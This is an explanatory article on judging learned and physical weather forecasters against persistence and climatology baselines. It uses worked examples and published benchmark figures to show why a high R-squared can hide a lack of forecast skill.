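# Judging a multivariate weather forecaster: persistence, climatology and statistical baselines, and the limits of R-squared

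## What is being judged and what counts as skill

A learned weather forecaster is a computer program that predicts the weather from patterns in past records. In numerical weather prediction (NWP), which national weather services have relied on for decades, a computer starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and solves the physical equations forward in time. Both methods produce numbers, such as tomorrow's noon temperature or the pressure in six hours, that anyone can later check. Meteorologists call this forecast verification. They use the word skill in a narrow sense, for the amount by which a forecaster's errors are smaller than those of a reference forecast, or baseline, which is usually so simple that it needs no model. A forecaster can have very small errors and still have no skill, most easily when the lead time, meaning how far ahead the forecast is issued, is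 short.

### From one weather station to the whole globe

Some of the smallest forecasters are networks that learn from a single weather station. *Deep learning-based method for weather forecasting* (Cheng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes one for Itoshima, a coastal city on the Japanese island of Kyushu. The station recorded temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction, solar radiation, rainfall and pressure every ten minutes over parts of 2021 and 2022, giving 37,585 readings. The network's only inputs are three consecutive readings (21 numbers), which it passes through one hidden layer to predict the seven values of the next reading, ten minutes ahead.

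A global model predicts the whole atmosphere at once. Sonny-ENS (Cheon, 2026) takes in 82 variables at each of 29,040 points around the Earth and predicts the same variables twelve hours later. It then uses its own output as the next input, repeating this until the forecast reaches 15 days. No network of stations covers the globe that evenly, so most such models learn from a reanalysis, a gridded estimate of past weather that one fixed system makes by blending observations with short physical forecasts. The usual choice is ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that describes the atmosphere hourly since 1940 on a grid of roughly 30 km.

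By late 2026 the global models are very good. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe a Google model that issues a new 15-day forecast every hour. Each forecast is an ensemble of 64 alternative futures, with hourly surface weather on a grid of about 11 km. Sonny-ENS took the equivalent of 2.7 days to train on a single graphics processor, and in 2022 it had lower errors than ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time. The German weather service has had its own learned model in full operation since 2 March 2026 (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026, *AICON*).

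Reanalysis is also no longer the only training data. WeatherNext 3 trains on satellite images and station readings as well, and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a network that forecasts directly from observations.

The global models showed their skill in variable-by-variable comparisons with the best physical forecasts in the world. None of that evidence carries over to a small station network with 21 inputs, so its skill has to be tested separately.

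### Start times, lead times and errors

A forecaster issues a forecast at the start time t for the moment t + τ, where τ is the lead time. The forecast value is f(t, τ), and the outcome o(t + τ) is the thermometer reading or reanalysis value for that moment. A multivariate forecaster produces one f for every variable. Each formula below takes one variable at one lead time and averages over N start times.

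MSE(τ) = (1/N) Σ [f(t, τ) − o(t + τ)]²

RMSE(τ) = √MSE(τ)

MAE(τ) = (1/N) Σ |f(t, τ) − o(t + τ)|

The error measures are the mean squared error, its square root, and the mean absolute error. For a global model, the average also runs over the grid points, weighted by area because the cells of a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles.

Papers define t differently, so it is worth checking which definition each one uses. The appendix to *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) counts t from the start of the forecast, as here. In *WeatherBench 2* (2023), which sets out a benchmark for global models, t is the time of the outcome. Confusing the two can make a comparison unfair. If a forecaster issues a 24-hour forecast at noon on Monday, a baseline for Tuesday noon may use Monday's noon reading but nothing later. If the baseline instead uses the last reading before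 Tuesday noon, a ten-minute forecast is being compared with a 24-hour one.

*Forecast verification*, a reference website by practising meteorologists, has a sample of ten daily temperature forecasts, small enough to work through by hand.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (°C) | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
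| Outcome (°C) | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Error (°C) | 6 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

The absolute errors add up to 28, so the MAE is 2.8 °C. The squared errors add up to 100, so the MSE is 10 and the RMSE is 3.2 °C. The RMSE is larger because squaring gives big misses more weight. The six-degree miss on day 1 accounts for 6 of the 28 degrees of absolute error, but 36 of the 100 units of squared error.

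Is 2.8 °C good? The table can't settle that, because it depends on how hard those ten days were to predict.

### Four terms, and eight days in April

One way to judge how hard a stretch of weather was to predict is to see how well a forecast made without a model would have done. At a made-up station, for example, the noon temperature on eight days in April is 14, 15, 16, 15, 13, 11, 10 and 10 °C, and the long-term noon average for those dates is 13 °C.

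That long-term average for the place, date and hour is the climatology. The climatology forecast is 13 °C every day, regardless of current conditions. An anomaly is a value minus its climatology, so the anomalies here are 1, 2, 3, 2, 0, −2, −3 and −3, a warm spell followed by a cold one. Persistence is the forecast that the latest observed value will not change. On day 1 it gives 14 °C for day 2, and on day 2 it gives 15 °C for day 3.

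Persistence does well when neighbouring values resemble each other. Autocorrelation (ρ) measures this resemblance as the correlation between a series and the same series a given time later. The eight days in this example average to the climatology, so ρ can be calculated directly from the anomalies. Each anomaly is multiplied by the next day's, and the sum of these products (29) is divided by the sum of the squared anomalies (40), which gives about 0.73. Successive values of most weather elements are positively correlated, according to the entry on *Persistence tendency* in the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology.

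Over days 2 to 8, persistence has an MAE of 1.1 °C at a lead time of one day, compared with 2.1 °C for climatology. At a lead time of three days, persistence forecasts the warmth of day 3 for the cold day 6, and its MAE is 3.2 °C, compared with 2.0 °C for climatology on the same days. So the harder baseline to beat can change with the lead time, even within one short series. Building both baselines properly from real records is a separate question, since even the averaging behind a climatology involves choices.

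### The skill score

With a baseline in hand, the comparison takes one line:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error)

*Forecast verification* defines skill more generally as the forecaster's improvement over the baseline divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would make. Because a perfect forecast has zero error, this reduces to the formula above. A score of 1 means no errors, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score, which has no lower limit, means worse than the baseline.

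In the example of the ten temperatures, persistence has no previous day's value to use for day 1, so all the forecasts have to be compared on days 2 to 10. *Forecast verification* suggests 14 °C as a climatology for the sample, which can serve as a second baseline.

| Days 2–10 | MAE (°C) | MSE (°C²) | RMSE (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 2.4 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Persistence | 4.6 | 27.7 | 5.3 |
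| Climatology | 4.8 | 31.4 | 5.6 |
| Skill against persistence | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

So the forecaster has skill on these nine days by either measure. Its skill score is 0.46 with absolute errors and 0.74 with squared errors, so a skill score should be reported with its error measure. The errors being compared should also cover the same days. Dividing the forecaster's ten-day MSE of 10 by the nine-day MSE of persistence would have given a score of 0.64, only because the first day, when the forecaster did badly, would count for the forecaster but not for persistence.

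The skill score also needs its baseline stated. The MSE skill against climatology is 0.77, a little higher than against persistence, because climatology was less accurate than persistence on this sample. The abstract of *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* reports general agreement that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, which here is persistence. R-squared, which papers on small networks often report first, has the same form as the MSE skill score, but its baseline is the average of the test data, which is usually very easy to beat.

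At the other extreme, Cheon uses ENS as the baseline and multiplies by 100. One day ahead in 2022, the average of the Sonny-ENS ensemble had an RMSE of 0.61 K for temperature two metres above the ground, where ENS had 0.85 K. That is a skill of 0.28. It looks modest next to the 0.74 above and is a far greater achievement, since the opponent is one of the best physical forecasting systems in existence. (Part of the margin comes from the starting data. Sonny-ENS started from ERA5, which draws on observations made after the start time, and its one-day errors on a related measure grew by 9 to 14% when Cheon started it from ECMWF's real-time analysis instead.)

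### Small errors without skill

Allan Murphy, a pioneer of verification, listed accuracy and skill as separate qualities of a forecast. Accuracy is how close the forecast is to the outcome, and skill is its accuracy relative to a baseline. They are kept separate because, as *Forecast verification* notes, forecasts may be more accurate "simply because the weather is easier to forecast".

Readings from the Itoshima station show how easily a forecast can achieve small errors. Cheng and colleagues print fourteen consecutive readings from the night of 15 October 2021, between midnight and ten past two. Persistence, which uses each reading as the forecast for the next, gives a mean absolute error of 0.06 hPa for pressure and 0.15 °C for temperature. No rain fell and the sun was down, so persistence predicts rainfall and solar radiation exactly in all thirteen forecasts. A neural network with the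 same errors would look very accurate, but its skill relative to persistence would be zero for pressure and temperature. For rainfall and radiation, the skill score would be undefined because its denominator, the baseline's error, is zero.

Two hours of a calm night are a tiny sample, and persistence would do worse on a showery afternoon. But a station record contains many calm nights, and an average over the whole record combines them with the hours that are hard to forecast.

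Seasons have the same effect. Suppose that a forecaster of next-day temperature at an inland station has an MAE of 1.0 °C in July and 2.4 °C in January, while persistence has an MAE of 1.0 °C in July and 4.0 °C in January (invented figures). The forecaster's error is lower in July, but its skill relative to persistence is zero that month and 0.40 in January. Its low July error is therefore no evidence that it is worth running. Location matters too. A model for a tropical island will nearly always have smaller temperature errors than a model for the Canadian prairies, largely because the island's temperature changes less from day to day.

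### The order of the judgement

It is best to fix the baselines first, before anyone has seen a score, because it is always possible to find a baseline that the forecaster beats. The error measures come next, for a similar reason and because a measure that suits temperature can mislead badly on rain or wind direction. The third step is to hold out test data covering weather that nobody has used to train or tune the forecaster. After that, it is worth checking what information the forecaster had at the start time and whether the test outcomes are measurements or another model's estimates.

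The test for chance comes last because it needs the complete series of errors from both forecasts. The nine-day sample would probably not pass. *Forecast verification* warns that skill scores are unstable in small samples, and in this one a single day's drop from 18 to 10 °C accounts for a quarter of persistence's squared error.

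## Why a high R-squared says little about a weather forecast

A forecaster can have an R-squared (coefficient of determination) of 0.97 on a series of weather readings, close to the maximum of 1, and still do worse than repeating the last reading. R-squared depends heavily on how closely neighbouring readings resemble each other and on how much of the variation comes from the season, the hour and the place, neither of which has anything to do with the forecaster.

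### One name, two formulas

The usual definition compares the squared errors with the spread of the outcomes:

R² = 1 − Σ (f − o)² / Σ (o − ō)²

Here ō is the average outcome in the test data. Dividing both sums by the number of forecasts gives 1 − MSE / variance, which is the MSE skill score with ō as the baseline. Nobody could have issued ō as a forecast, because the average of the test period is unknown until the period ends. Although this baseline uses hindsight, it ignores the current weather, the month and the hour.

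In the ten-day temperature sample from the previous section, the outcomes average 14.2 °C and their squared deviations from that average add up to 508. The squared errors add up to 100, so R-squared is 0.80. Leaving out day 1, the forecaster's worst miss, improves the MSE from 10 to 7.1 but lowers R-squared to 0.74, because the day 1 reading of −1 °C was so far from the average that the squared deviations add up to only 251 without it. This is why R-squared values from different stations or test periods are hard to compare.

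The other definition is the square of r, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Both definitions go by the same name because they agree in the setting where most people learn them, a straight-line fit by least squares, scored on the data used for the fit. The phrase "variance explained" applies to that setting too. *Coefficient of Determination* (Gundersen, 2021) shows that splitting the variance into explained and unexplained parts depends on the cross-terms being zero, which least squares guarantees. When a neural network is scored on new data, the cross-terms need not be zero.

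Allan Murphy worked out in 1988 how far apart the two can drift. The documentation of climpred, a software package for verifying climate predictions, lists the parts of his formula, which for R-squared reads:

R² = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − ((f̄ − ō)/s_o)²

Here s_f and s_o are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, and f̄ is the average forecast. The middle term penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little, and the last term penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average. Squared correlation leaves out both penalties. In the ten-day sample, the sum is 0.836 − 0.020 − 0.013 = 0.803, so the choice of definition of R-squared hardly matters there.

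The choice between the two definitions of R-squared matters a great deal if something is wrong with the forecasts. Suppose a programming error converts the ten forecasts to Fahrenheit while the outcomes stay in Celsius. The forecast for day 1 becomes 41 and the one for day 10 becomes 73. The squared correlation is still 0.84, because multiplying every forecast by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change a correlation. R-squared by the usual definition drops to about −39.

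Some statisticians still prefer the squared correlation. Christensen (2007), in *General Prediction Theory and the Role of R2*, calls it the appropriate measure of a model's overall predictive ability. This view has some merit, because anyone with a record of past forecasts can fit a straight-line correction that removes both kinds of bias. But people who use the forecasts as issued are still exposed to those biases, and a correlation is no easier to interpret than the usual R-squared when neighbouring values are similar. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, predicted the next day's close of the S&P 500 share index with five kinds of linear regression. Each had a correlation of 0.9971 with the outcomes, but persistence had a correlation of 0.9973 and a smaller RMSE (53.2 index points, against 54.6 for the best regression).

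R-squared also depends on which total sum of squares the software uses. SAS's *Statistics of Fit* lists two versions, one measured from the mean and one measured from zero. The version measured from zero gives even poor forecasts of a variable like air pressure a high R-squared. If pressure averages 1,013 hPa with a standard deviation of 8 hPa, a constant forecast of 1,000 hPa would score 0.9998.

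### What persistence scores

How well does a forecast without a model do on this scale? For a stationary series, meaning one whose average, variance σ² and autocorrelation stay the same over time, the answer takes two lines of algebra. Persistence forecasts x(t) for the moment t + τ, so its error is x(t) − x(t + τ). The average square of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here is ρσ²:

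MSE of persistence = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

R² of persistence = 1 − 2(1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1

Damped persistence multiplies today's anomaly by a factor a before using it as the forecast. Its MSE is (1 + a² − 2aρ)σ², which is smallest when a = ρ. The MSE is then (1 − ρ²)σ², and R-squared is ρ². Murphy's formula gives the same results. Undamped persistence forecasts have a correlation of ρ with outcomes and the right average, but they vary too much. This lowers R-squared by (1 − ρ)², and damping with a = ρ removes that penalty.

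The last column of the table shows what an R-squared of 0.97 is worth in each case, as skill over persistence.

| Autocorrelation ρ | R² of persistence | R² of damped persistence | Skill over persistence of a model with R² = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 | −14 |

That column comes from dividing the model's MSE, (1 − R²)σ², by that of persistence:

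skill over persistence = 1 − (1 − R²) / (2(1 − ρ))

With an R-squared of 0.97 and an autocorrelation of ρ = 0.99, the skill over persistence is 1 − 0.03/0.02 = −0.5, so the model's squared error is 50% larger than that of persistence. The skill is zero when ρ = (1 + R²)/2. A model with an R-squared of 0.97 therefore has no skill over persistence once ρ reaches 0.985, and a model with an R-squared of 0.90 has none once ρ reaches 0.95.

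Persistence beats a constant forecast only when ρ is above 0.5, while damped persistence is at least as good as either at any ρ. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists had published both results more than thirty years before that paper, but the results had "relatively little if any impact" on how people verify forecasts.

The same R-squared can be poor at ten minutes and excellent at one day, because autocorrelation falls as the lead time grows. The made-up April station in the previous section had an autocorrelation of about 0.73 from one noon to the next. If its anomalies fade at a steady rate, ρ is 0.73 raised to the power of the lead time in days. Persistence then scores 0.996 at ten minutes, 0.97 at one hour, 0.85 at six hours, 0.46 at one day and −0.22 at three days. Real readings also contain instrument noise,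 which would lower the ten-minute figure a little. A network that predicts ten minutes ahead should therefore score above 0.99 to be of interest.

R-squared also depends on whether a model predicts a value or the change in that value. Econbrowser's *On R-squared and economic prediction* shows this with monthly financial data from 1953 to 2013. A regression of the S&P 500 on its own value a month earlier has an R-squared of 0.997. Rewriting the equation to predict the change in the index leaves every prediction and error the same, but R-squared drops almost to zero. The effect does not require a long upward trend like that of share prices. For the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds, which ended the period not far from where it began, R-squared drops from 0.992 to 0.136.

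Computing R-squared on changes instead of levels affects only the denominator, which becomes the variance of the changes. Since the changes average close to zero, their variance nearly equals the MSE of persistence. R-squared on changes is therefore approximately the skill score against persistence, and the interest-rate model's squared error is about 14% lower than that of persistence.

No value of R-squared marks a good forecast in general. *Measuring Predictability* (Diebold, 2015) makes this point with a first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fraction φ of the one before plus a random shock. Even someone who knew φ exactly could not predict the shocks, which limits R-squared one step ahead to φ². If φ is 0.5, the best possible forecast has an R-squared of 0.25. Damped persistence reaches this limit because φ is also the autocorrelation at one step.

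Real weather is more predictable than that, because other variables and other places carry information about future weather. *R² bounds for predictive models* (Mitchell, Robertson and Wright, 2018) uses the statistics of a single series to derive limits on the R-squared of the best possible multivariate model for it, and applies them to consumer price inflation. The limits can be tight, which may explain why economic models with many variables so often fail to beat models with one. In weather, extra variables can improve forecasts much more, as the global figures below show.

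Statisticians have worried about R-squared on time series for half a century. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, criticized economists for continuing to publish regressions with a seemingly excellent R-squared and strongly autocorrelated errors. Nelson (1976) devoted an article in the *American Statistician* to the question, *The Interpretation of R2 in Autoregressive-Moving Average Time Series Models*.

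### Seasons, hours and places

Autocorrelation inflates R-squared most at short lead times, while the seasonal cycle inflates it at every lead time. Over a full year of test data, most of the variance in temperature at a mid-latitude station comes from the difference between summer and winter, so a forecaster can explain most of it using only the date.

If a station's normal temperature follows a yearly sine wave that swings 10 °C above and below its annual average, the seasonal cycle has a variance of 50. Anomalies with a standard deviation of 3 °C add 9, for a total of 59. The table compares R-squared on the raw temperatures with R-squared on the anomalies, where climatology scores zero. The persistence forecast has a lead time of one day, and the anomalies have an autocorrelation of 0.73 at that lead.

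| Forecast | MSE (°C²) | R² on temperatures | R² on anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 9.0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Persistence | 4.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| A good forecaster | 2.25 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

All three forecasts look excellent on the raw temperatures, and the R-squared values of the calendar-based forecast and the good forecaster differ by only 0.11. The daily cycle has the same effect on hourly data, especially for solar radiation, where a forecast can get a high R-squared just from the time of sunrise.

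Hydrologists use the same formula, which they call Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, and have argued about it for decades, partly because a model can score well by reproducing little more than the seasonal cycle. This can happen with a river that swells with snowmelt every spring, because its flow varies widely around the annual mean. Some hydrologists replace the constant mean with the average flow for the time of year as the baseline. Others have decomposed the formula, much as Murphy did, and built a different index from correlation, bias and variability.

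Pooling places with different climates has the same effect as pooling seasons. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes an imaginary planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. The daily maximum temperature varies randomly around +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Each island's forecasts are random draws from that island's climate, unrelated to the day's actual temperature. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. Three standard scores for yes-or-no events, computed over both islands together, all indicated skill, and the apparent skill grew as the climates moved further apart.

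The same arithmetic applies to R-squared, which Hamill and Juras did not examine. If the forecast for each island is that island's average, the MSE is 1 and the variance of the pooled data is 1 + α². The pooled R-squared is then α²/(1 + α²), which is 0.5 for α = 1, 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.9 for α = 3, although R-squared is zero on either island alone.

The effect is large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US precipitation forecasts, made one to two days ahead, on how well they predicted more than 5 mm in a day. They used the equitable threat score, which counts correct warnings after deducting those expected by luck. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they grouped the grid points by how often such rain falls there and averaged the groups' scores.

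Pooling also gives some places far more weight than others. In a second simulation, the forecasts for island 1 were worthless and those for island 2 had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcomes. When the weather was equally variable on both islands, the pooled threat score was 0.19, close to halfway between the separate scores of 0.00 and 0.42. When island 2's weather had three times the standard deviation of island 1's, island 2's score rose to 0.53 and the pooled score to 0.50, so island 1 barely affected the pooled score. A pooled R-squared similarly gives the prairies much more weight than the tropics, where the weather varies less, because it adds up squared errors and squared deviations before dividing.

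Hamill and Juras suggest checking, before scoring any model, that the scoring program gives climatological forecasts zero skill. The usual R-squared would give them a score above zero at any station with seasons.

### A global benchmark converted to R-squared

*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) reports errors for simple and sophisticated global forecasts, which show both effects. The outcomes are ERA5 data for 2017 and 2018 on a coarse grid of about 5.6 degrees. One baseline is a constant climatology, a single mean over all times from 1979 to 2016, and its errors can stand in for the spread of the outcomes when calculating R-squared.

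The conversion makes sense only if that mean is calculated separately for each grid point. A single global mean would be off by tens of degrees at the poles and in the tropics, but the constant climatology's RMSE for two-metre temperature is 6.07 K, so the mean must be local. Differences between places therefore do not inflate the values below, but differences between seasons and times of day do. Each value is 1 minus the square of the forecast's RMSE divided by the constant climatology's RMSE, for forecasts three days ahead.

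| Forecast | Geopotential at 500 hPa | Temperature at 850 hPa | Temperature at 2 m | Rain in 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.76 | −0.87 |
| Weekly climatology | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Linear regression | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Small neural network | 0.66 | 0.73 | | |
| ECMWF's operational forecast | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

(Geopotential at 500 hPa describes the height of that pressure level, at around 5.5 km, and with it the pattern of highs and lows. The 850 hPa level is at about 1.5 km. The values are approximate, because the benchmark averages one RMSE per forecast, the constant comes from the training years, and ECMWF's figures for the last two columns cover only 2018.)

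A persistence forecast that reuses temperature readings from three days earlier has an R-squared of 0.76 for temperature near the ground, because the readings come from the right hour of the day and very nearly the right time of year. At five days the R-squared is still 0.71. A table of averages for each calendar week, which uses no current weather data, scores 0.72. Rasp and colleagues also ran a version of ECMWF's physical model on a grid of about 310 km, and its three-day forecasts of the same variable score 0.72 as well. Those forecasts had a larger error than persistence (3.21 K against 3.00 K), though their R-squared would look respectable if reported alone.

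The same persistence forecast does badly on rain. Its R-squared of −0.87 corresponds to an autocorrelation of only about 0.06, since Monday morning's rain is a poor guide to Thursday morning's. Even ECMWF's forecast has an R-squared of zero for rain, though it is still useful. Squared error counts a shower forecast in slightly the wrong place as two errors, one where the rain was forecast and one where it fell. Rasp and colleagues also warn that rain in ERA5 often differs a lot from observations.

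So at the same lead time, an R-squared of 0.76 is poor for surface temperature, middling for the pressure pattern and extraordinarily good for six-hourly rain. When a paper reports only a single R-squared for each variable, readers have to guess which of these cases applies.

### Household electricity and Los Angeles smog

Few papers report the R-squared of persistence alongside that of their model. Two that do come from related fields, where the time series behave much like weather readings.

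In *Beyond Weather Correlation*, Ukwatta Hewage and Wu (2026) predicted the electricity use of two Melbourne households five minutes ahead. Their main model was an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a sequence step by step, given the previous two hours of consumption. The abstract stresses the comparison between this model and a network given only the time of day and the day's weather.

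| R² on test data | House 3 | House 4 (with solar panels) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.883 | 0.865 |
| Persistence | 0.878 | 0.851 |
| Weather network | −0.055 | 0.410 |
| Same time yesterday | −0.401 | 0.213 |

Against the weather network, the LSTM leads by 94 percentage points at House 3. Its lead over persistence is half a point. To turn two R-squared values from the same test data into a skill score, divide the model's shortfall from 1 by the baseline's:

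skill = 1 − (1 − R² of the model) / (1 − R² of the baseline)

This gives 0.04 for House 3 and 0.09 for House 4. The paper takes the lead over persistence as evidence that the LSTM has learned the daily pattern of use, but damped persistence could almost fully explain the House 3 result. An R-squared of 0.878 for persistence implies an autocorrelation of 0.939, so damped persistence should score 0.939², or 0.882. The LSTM, with 10,451 parameters, appears to score only 0.001 higher than persistence with a single damping factor. At House 4 the expected score is 0.857, which leaves the LSTM a somewhat larger margin.

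Even these margins are uncertain because the two networks had different test sets. The LSTM's test set at House 3 contained 45,375 five-minute windows and the weather network's contained 23,503 records, so their R-squared values have different denominators. A different stretch of test data could easily reverse the order of two values that differ by 0.005.

The Los Angeles example comes from Stanford's data science course *Backtesting and Time Series Validation*. It uses linear regression to predict the next day's air quality index, which rises with pollution, from the previous day's value, the averages of the last three and seven days, and the date. The course trains the regression on data from 2021 and 2022 and tests it on 2023. The regression's R-squared was 0.686, compared with 0.662 for persistence.

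The order reverses for absolute error, with an MAE of 16.4 index points for the regression and 16.1 for persistence. Damping is probably the reason here too. The regression gives yesterday's value a weight of 0.76 and pulls its forecasts towards the average, which reduces the biggest misses after smoky days but slightly increases the error on many ordinary days. This lowers the squared error, which gives large misses more weight, but not the absolute error. The ρ² formula again predicts the result closely, with an expected 0.69 for damped persistence.

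Stanford then refitted the regression before each month of 2023 and scored the months separately. R-squared ranged from −0.61 in March to 0.61 in August, yet March had the year's lowest mean absolute error, 6.8, compared with 23.8 in August. Pollution barely varied in March, so even small errors exceeded the spread around that month's mean. In August the index rose as high as 208, and large errors were still small relative to the month's variation.

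No single month scored as high as the full year's 0.686. The difference between clean and smoky months raises the annual score, just as the difference between the two islands' climates raised their pooled score. That increase doesn't help someone who wants to know tomorrow's air quality, because they already know what month it is.

### Where R-squared is still useful

R-squared is useful because it has no units and, on a fixed set of test outcomes, ranks forecasters in the same order as the MSE. But it can mislead readers who treat it as an absolute measure of forecast quality. Authors can avoid most of this problem by computing R-squared on anomalies, reporting a separate value for each variable and lead time, and printing the baseline's value beside the model's.

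Using anomalies changes R-squared most at long lead times. The WeatherBench figures for two-metre temperature show the size of the change if the weekly climatology replaces the constant one as the forecast that scores zero.

| Temperature at 2 m | 3 days, against constant | 3 days, against weekly climatology | 5 days, against constant | 5 days, against weekly climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.71 | −0.05 |
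| Linear regression | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| ECMWF's operational forecast | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the weekly columns show how far apart the forecasts are. Persistence, which looked respectable at five days, turns out to be slightly worse than the calendar. The linear regression loses about half its score and keeps a clear advantage over both baselines, which is good evidence that it learned something about the weather. (A weekly average still leaves part of the daily cycle in the anomalies, so a finer climatology would lower the values further.)

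The climatology should come from earlier years, as it did in *Sub-Seasonal Climate Forecasting via Machine Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020), which predicted average temperatures over the United States for the third and fourth weeks ahead. The paper standardised temperatures by the mean and spread for each day of the year over three decades, then measured "relative R-squared" against the long-term average. Most of its ten models scored zero or below. With raw temperatures and a constant mean, the seasonal cycle alone would have given all ten a misleadingly high score.

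Several of those models did beat climatology when He and colleagues judged them by cosine similarity, which, like correlation, does not measure whether the predicted anomalies are the right size. Predicted anomalies can therefore correlate positively with observed ones even when the MSE is no better than climatology's. Murphy's formula also covers this case. In *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, Murphy and Epstein (1989) applied the same kind of decomposition to a skill score with historical climatology as its baseline, to study the anomaly correlation that weather centres commonly report. If the correlation is decent but the skill is near zero, the forecasts are biased or their anomalies are too large, and a simple correction may help.

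Calculating R-squared separately for each lead time also shows how quickly a series becomes unpredictable. Bhansali (1993), in *Estimation of the Prediction Error Variance and an R2 Measure*, studied how to estimate the R-squared achievable at each lead time from a series' own past. A multivariate weather model ought to exceed those values, since the other variables are the reason for building it.

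Many published results report only an R-squared on raw values, with no baseline. A reader can still test such a result with one line of code, by computing the autocorrelation at the paper's lead time from a year of readings at the same station, or at a nearby one with a similar climate. If the autocorrelation is above (1 + R²)/2, the model probably does worse than repeating the last reading.

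## Persistence and climatology: building the first baselines

A year of readings is enough to identify a forecaster that does worse than repeating the latest value. Beating that baseline proves little, because it is often the weakest form of persistence. Using the 3 p.m. temperature as the forecast for 3 a.m., for example, ignores the fact that nights are colder. Two of the better forms need a climatology, so it makes sense to build the persistence and climatology baselines together.

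### Versions of persistence

In the table, o(t) is the latest reading, τ is the lead time, and c is the climatology for the given date and hour. G is the solar radiation that would reach the ground under a cloudless sky, which depends mainly on the sun's position.

| Version | Forecast for the moment t + τ | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | o(t) | Pressure, and most variables a few minutes ahead |
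| Same hour yesterday | o(t + τ − 24 h) | Temperature and humidity at a station with a short record |
| Persisted anomaly | c(t + τ) + [o(t) − c(t)] | Temperature up to about a day ahead |
| Damped persistence | c(t + τ) + a(τ) · [o(t) − c(t)] | Almost any variable at any lead time |
| Moved rain pattern | The rain now falling where the pattern will arrive from | Rain up to a few hours ahead |
| Constant clear-sky ratio | G(t + τ) · o(t) / G(t) | Solar radiation later the same day |

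Suppose a thermometer reads 22 °C at 15:00 on a spring day and the forecast is for 03:00, twelve hours later. The climatology for that date is 18 °C at 15:00 and 9 °C at 03:00. Repeating the last value gives 22 °C, which does not account for cooling overnight. Using the same hour of the previous day gives whatever the thermometer read at 03:00 that morning, say 11 °C. This captures the daily cycle without a long record, but leaves out the twelve hours of readings since then. The persisted anomaly uses both the newest reading and the daily cycle. The afternoon was 4 °C warmer than normal, so the forecast for 03:00 is 9 + 4 = 13 °C.

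The same-hour version needs adjusting at lead times beyond a day. A 30-hour forecast issued at 15:00 on Monday is for 21:00 on Tuesday. The formula in the table would use Monday's 21:00 reading, which doesn't exist yet, so the baseline has to use Sunday's 21:00 reading instead.

Damped persistence shrinks the anomaly before adding it back. The best factor a(τ) is the autocorrelation of the anomalies at lead time τ, calculated from the training years. For the eight April days in the first section, it was 0.73 at one day. If anomalies fade at a steady rate, the factor for twelve hours is √0.73, or 0.85, and the forecast for 03:00 becomes 9 + 0.85 × 4 = 12.4 °C.

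The definition in climpred's *Baseline Forecasts* assumes this kind of steady fading, so that an anomaly v(0) becomes v(0)e^(−αt) after time t. A factor of 0.73 per day corresponds to α = 0.31. Real anomalies may not fade exponentially, so with several years of data it is safer to estimate a separate factor for each lead time, and perhaps for summer and winter too.

Damped persistence is sometimes the operational forecast itself. Barnston (2010) describes a seasonal forecasting system that needed sea surface temperatures months in advance. Outside the tropics, the system damped the previous month's anomaly with an e-folding time of three months, which leaves 72% of it after one month and 14% after six. ENSO–CLIPER, a related baseline that Lloyd Hughes (2004) describes, combines persistence and climatology with the recent month-to-month trend. Knaff and Landsea developed it in 1997 as a "no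 skill" control for models that predict El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific.

Rain needs a different baseline because it moves. A shower 20 km west of a town, travelling east at 40 km/h, should arrive in half an hour, even though the town's last reading is zero. The baseline for rain therefore shifts the latest radar picture along its direction of travel without changing its shape or intensity. Forecasters usually estimate the motion by matching two successive radar pictures, because the wind at a surface station can differ a lot from the wind a few kilometres up that carries the shower. A station without radar data can't use this baseline, but anyone judging a forecaster that uses radar data should include it.

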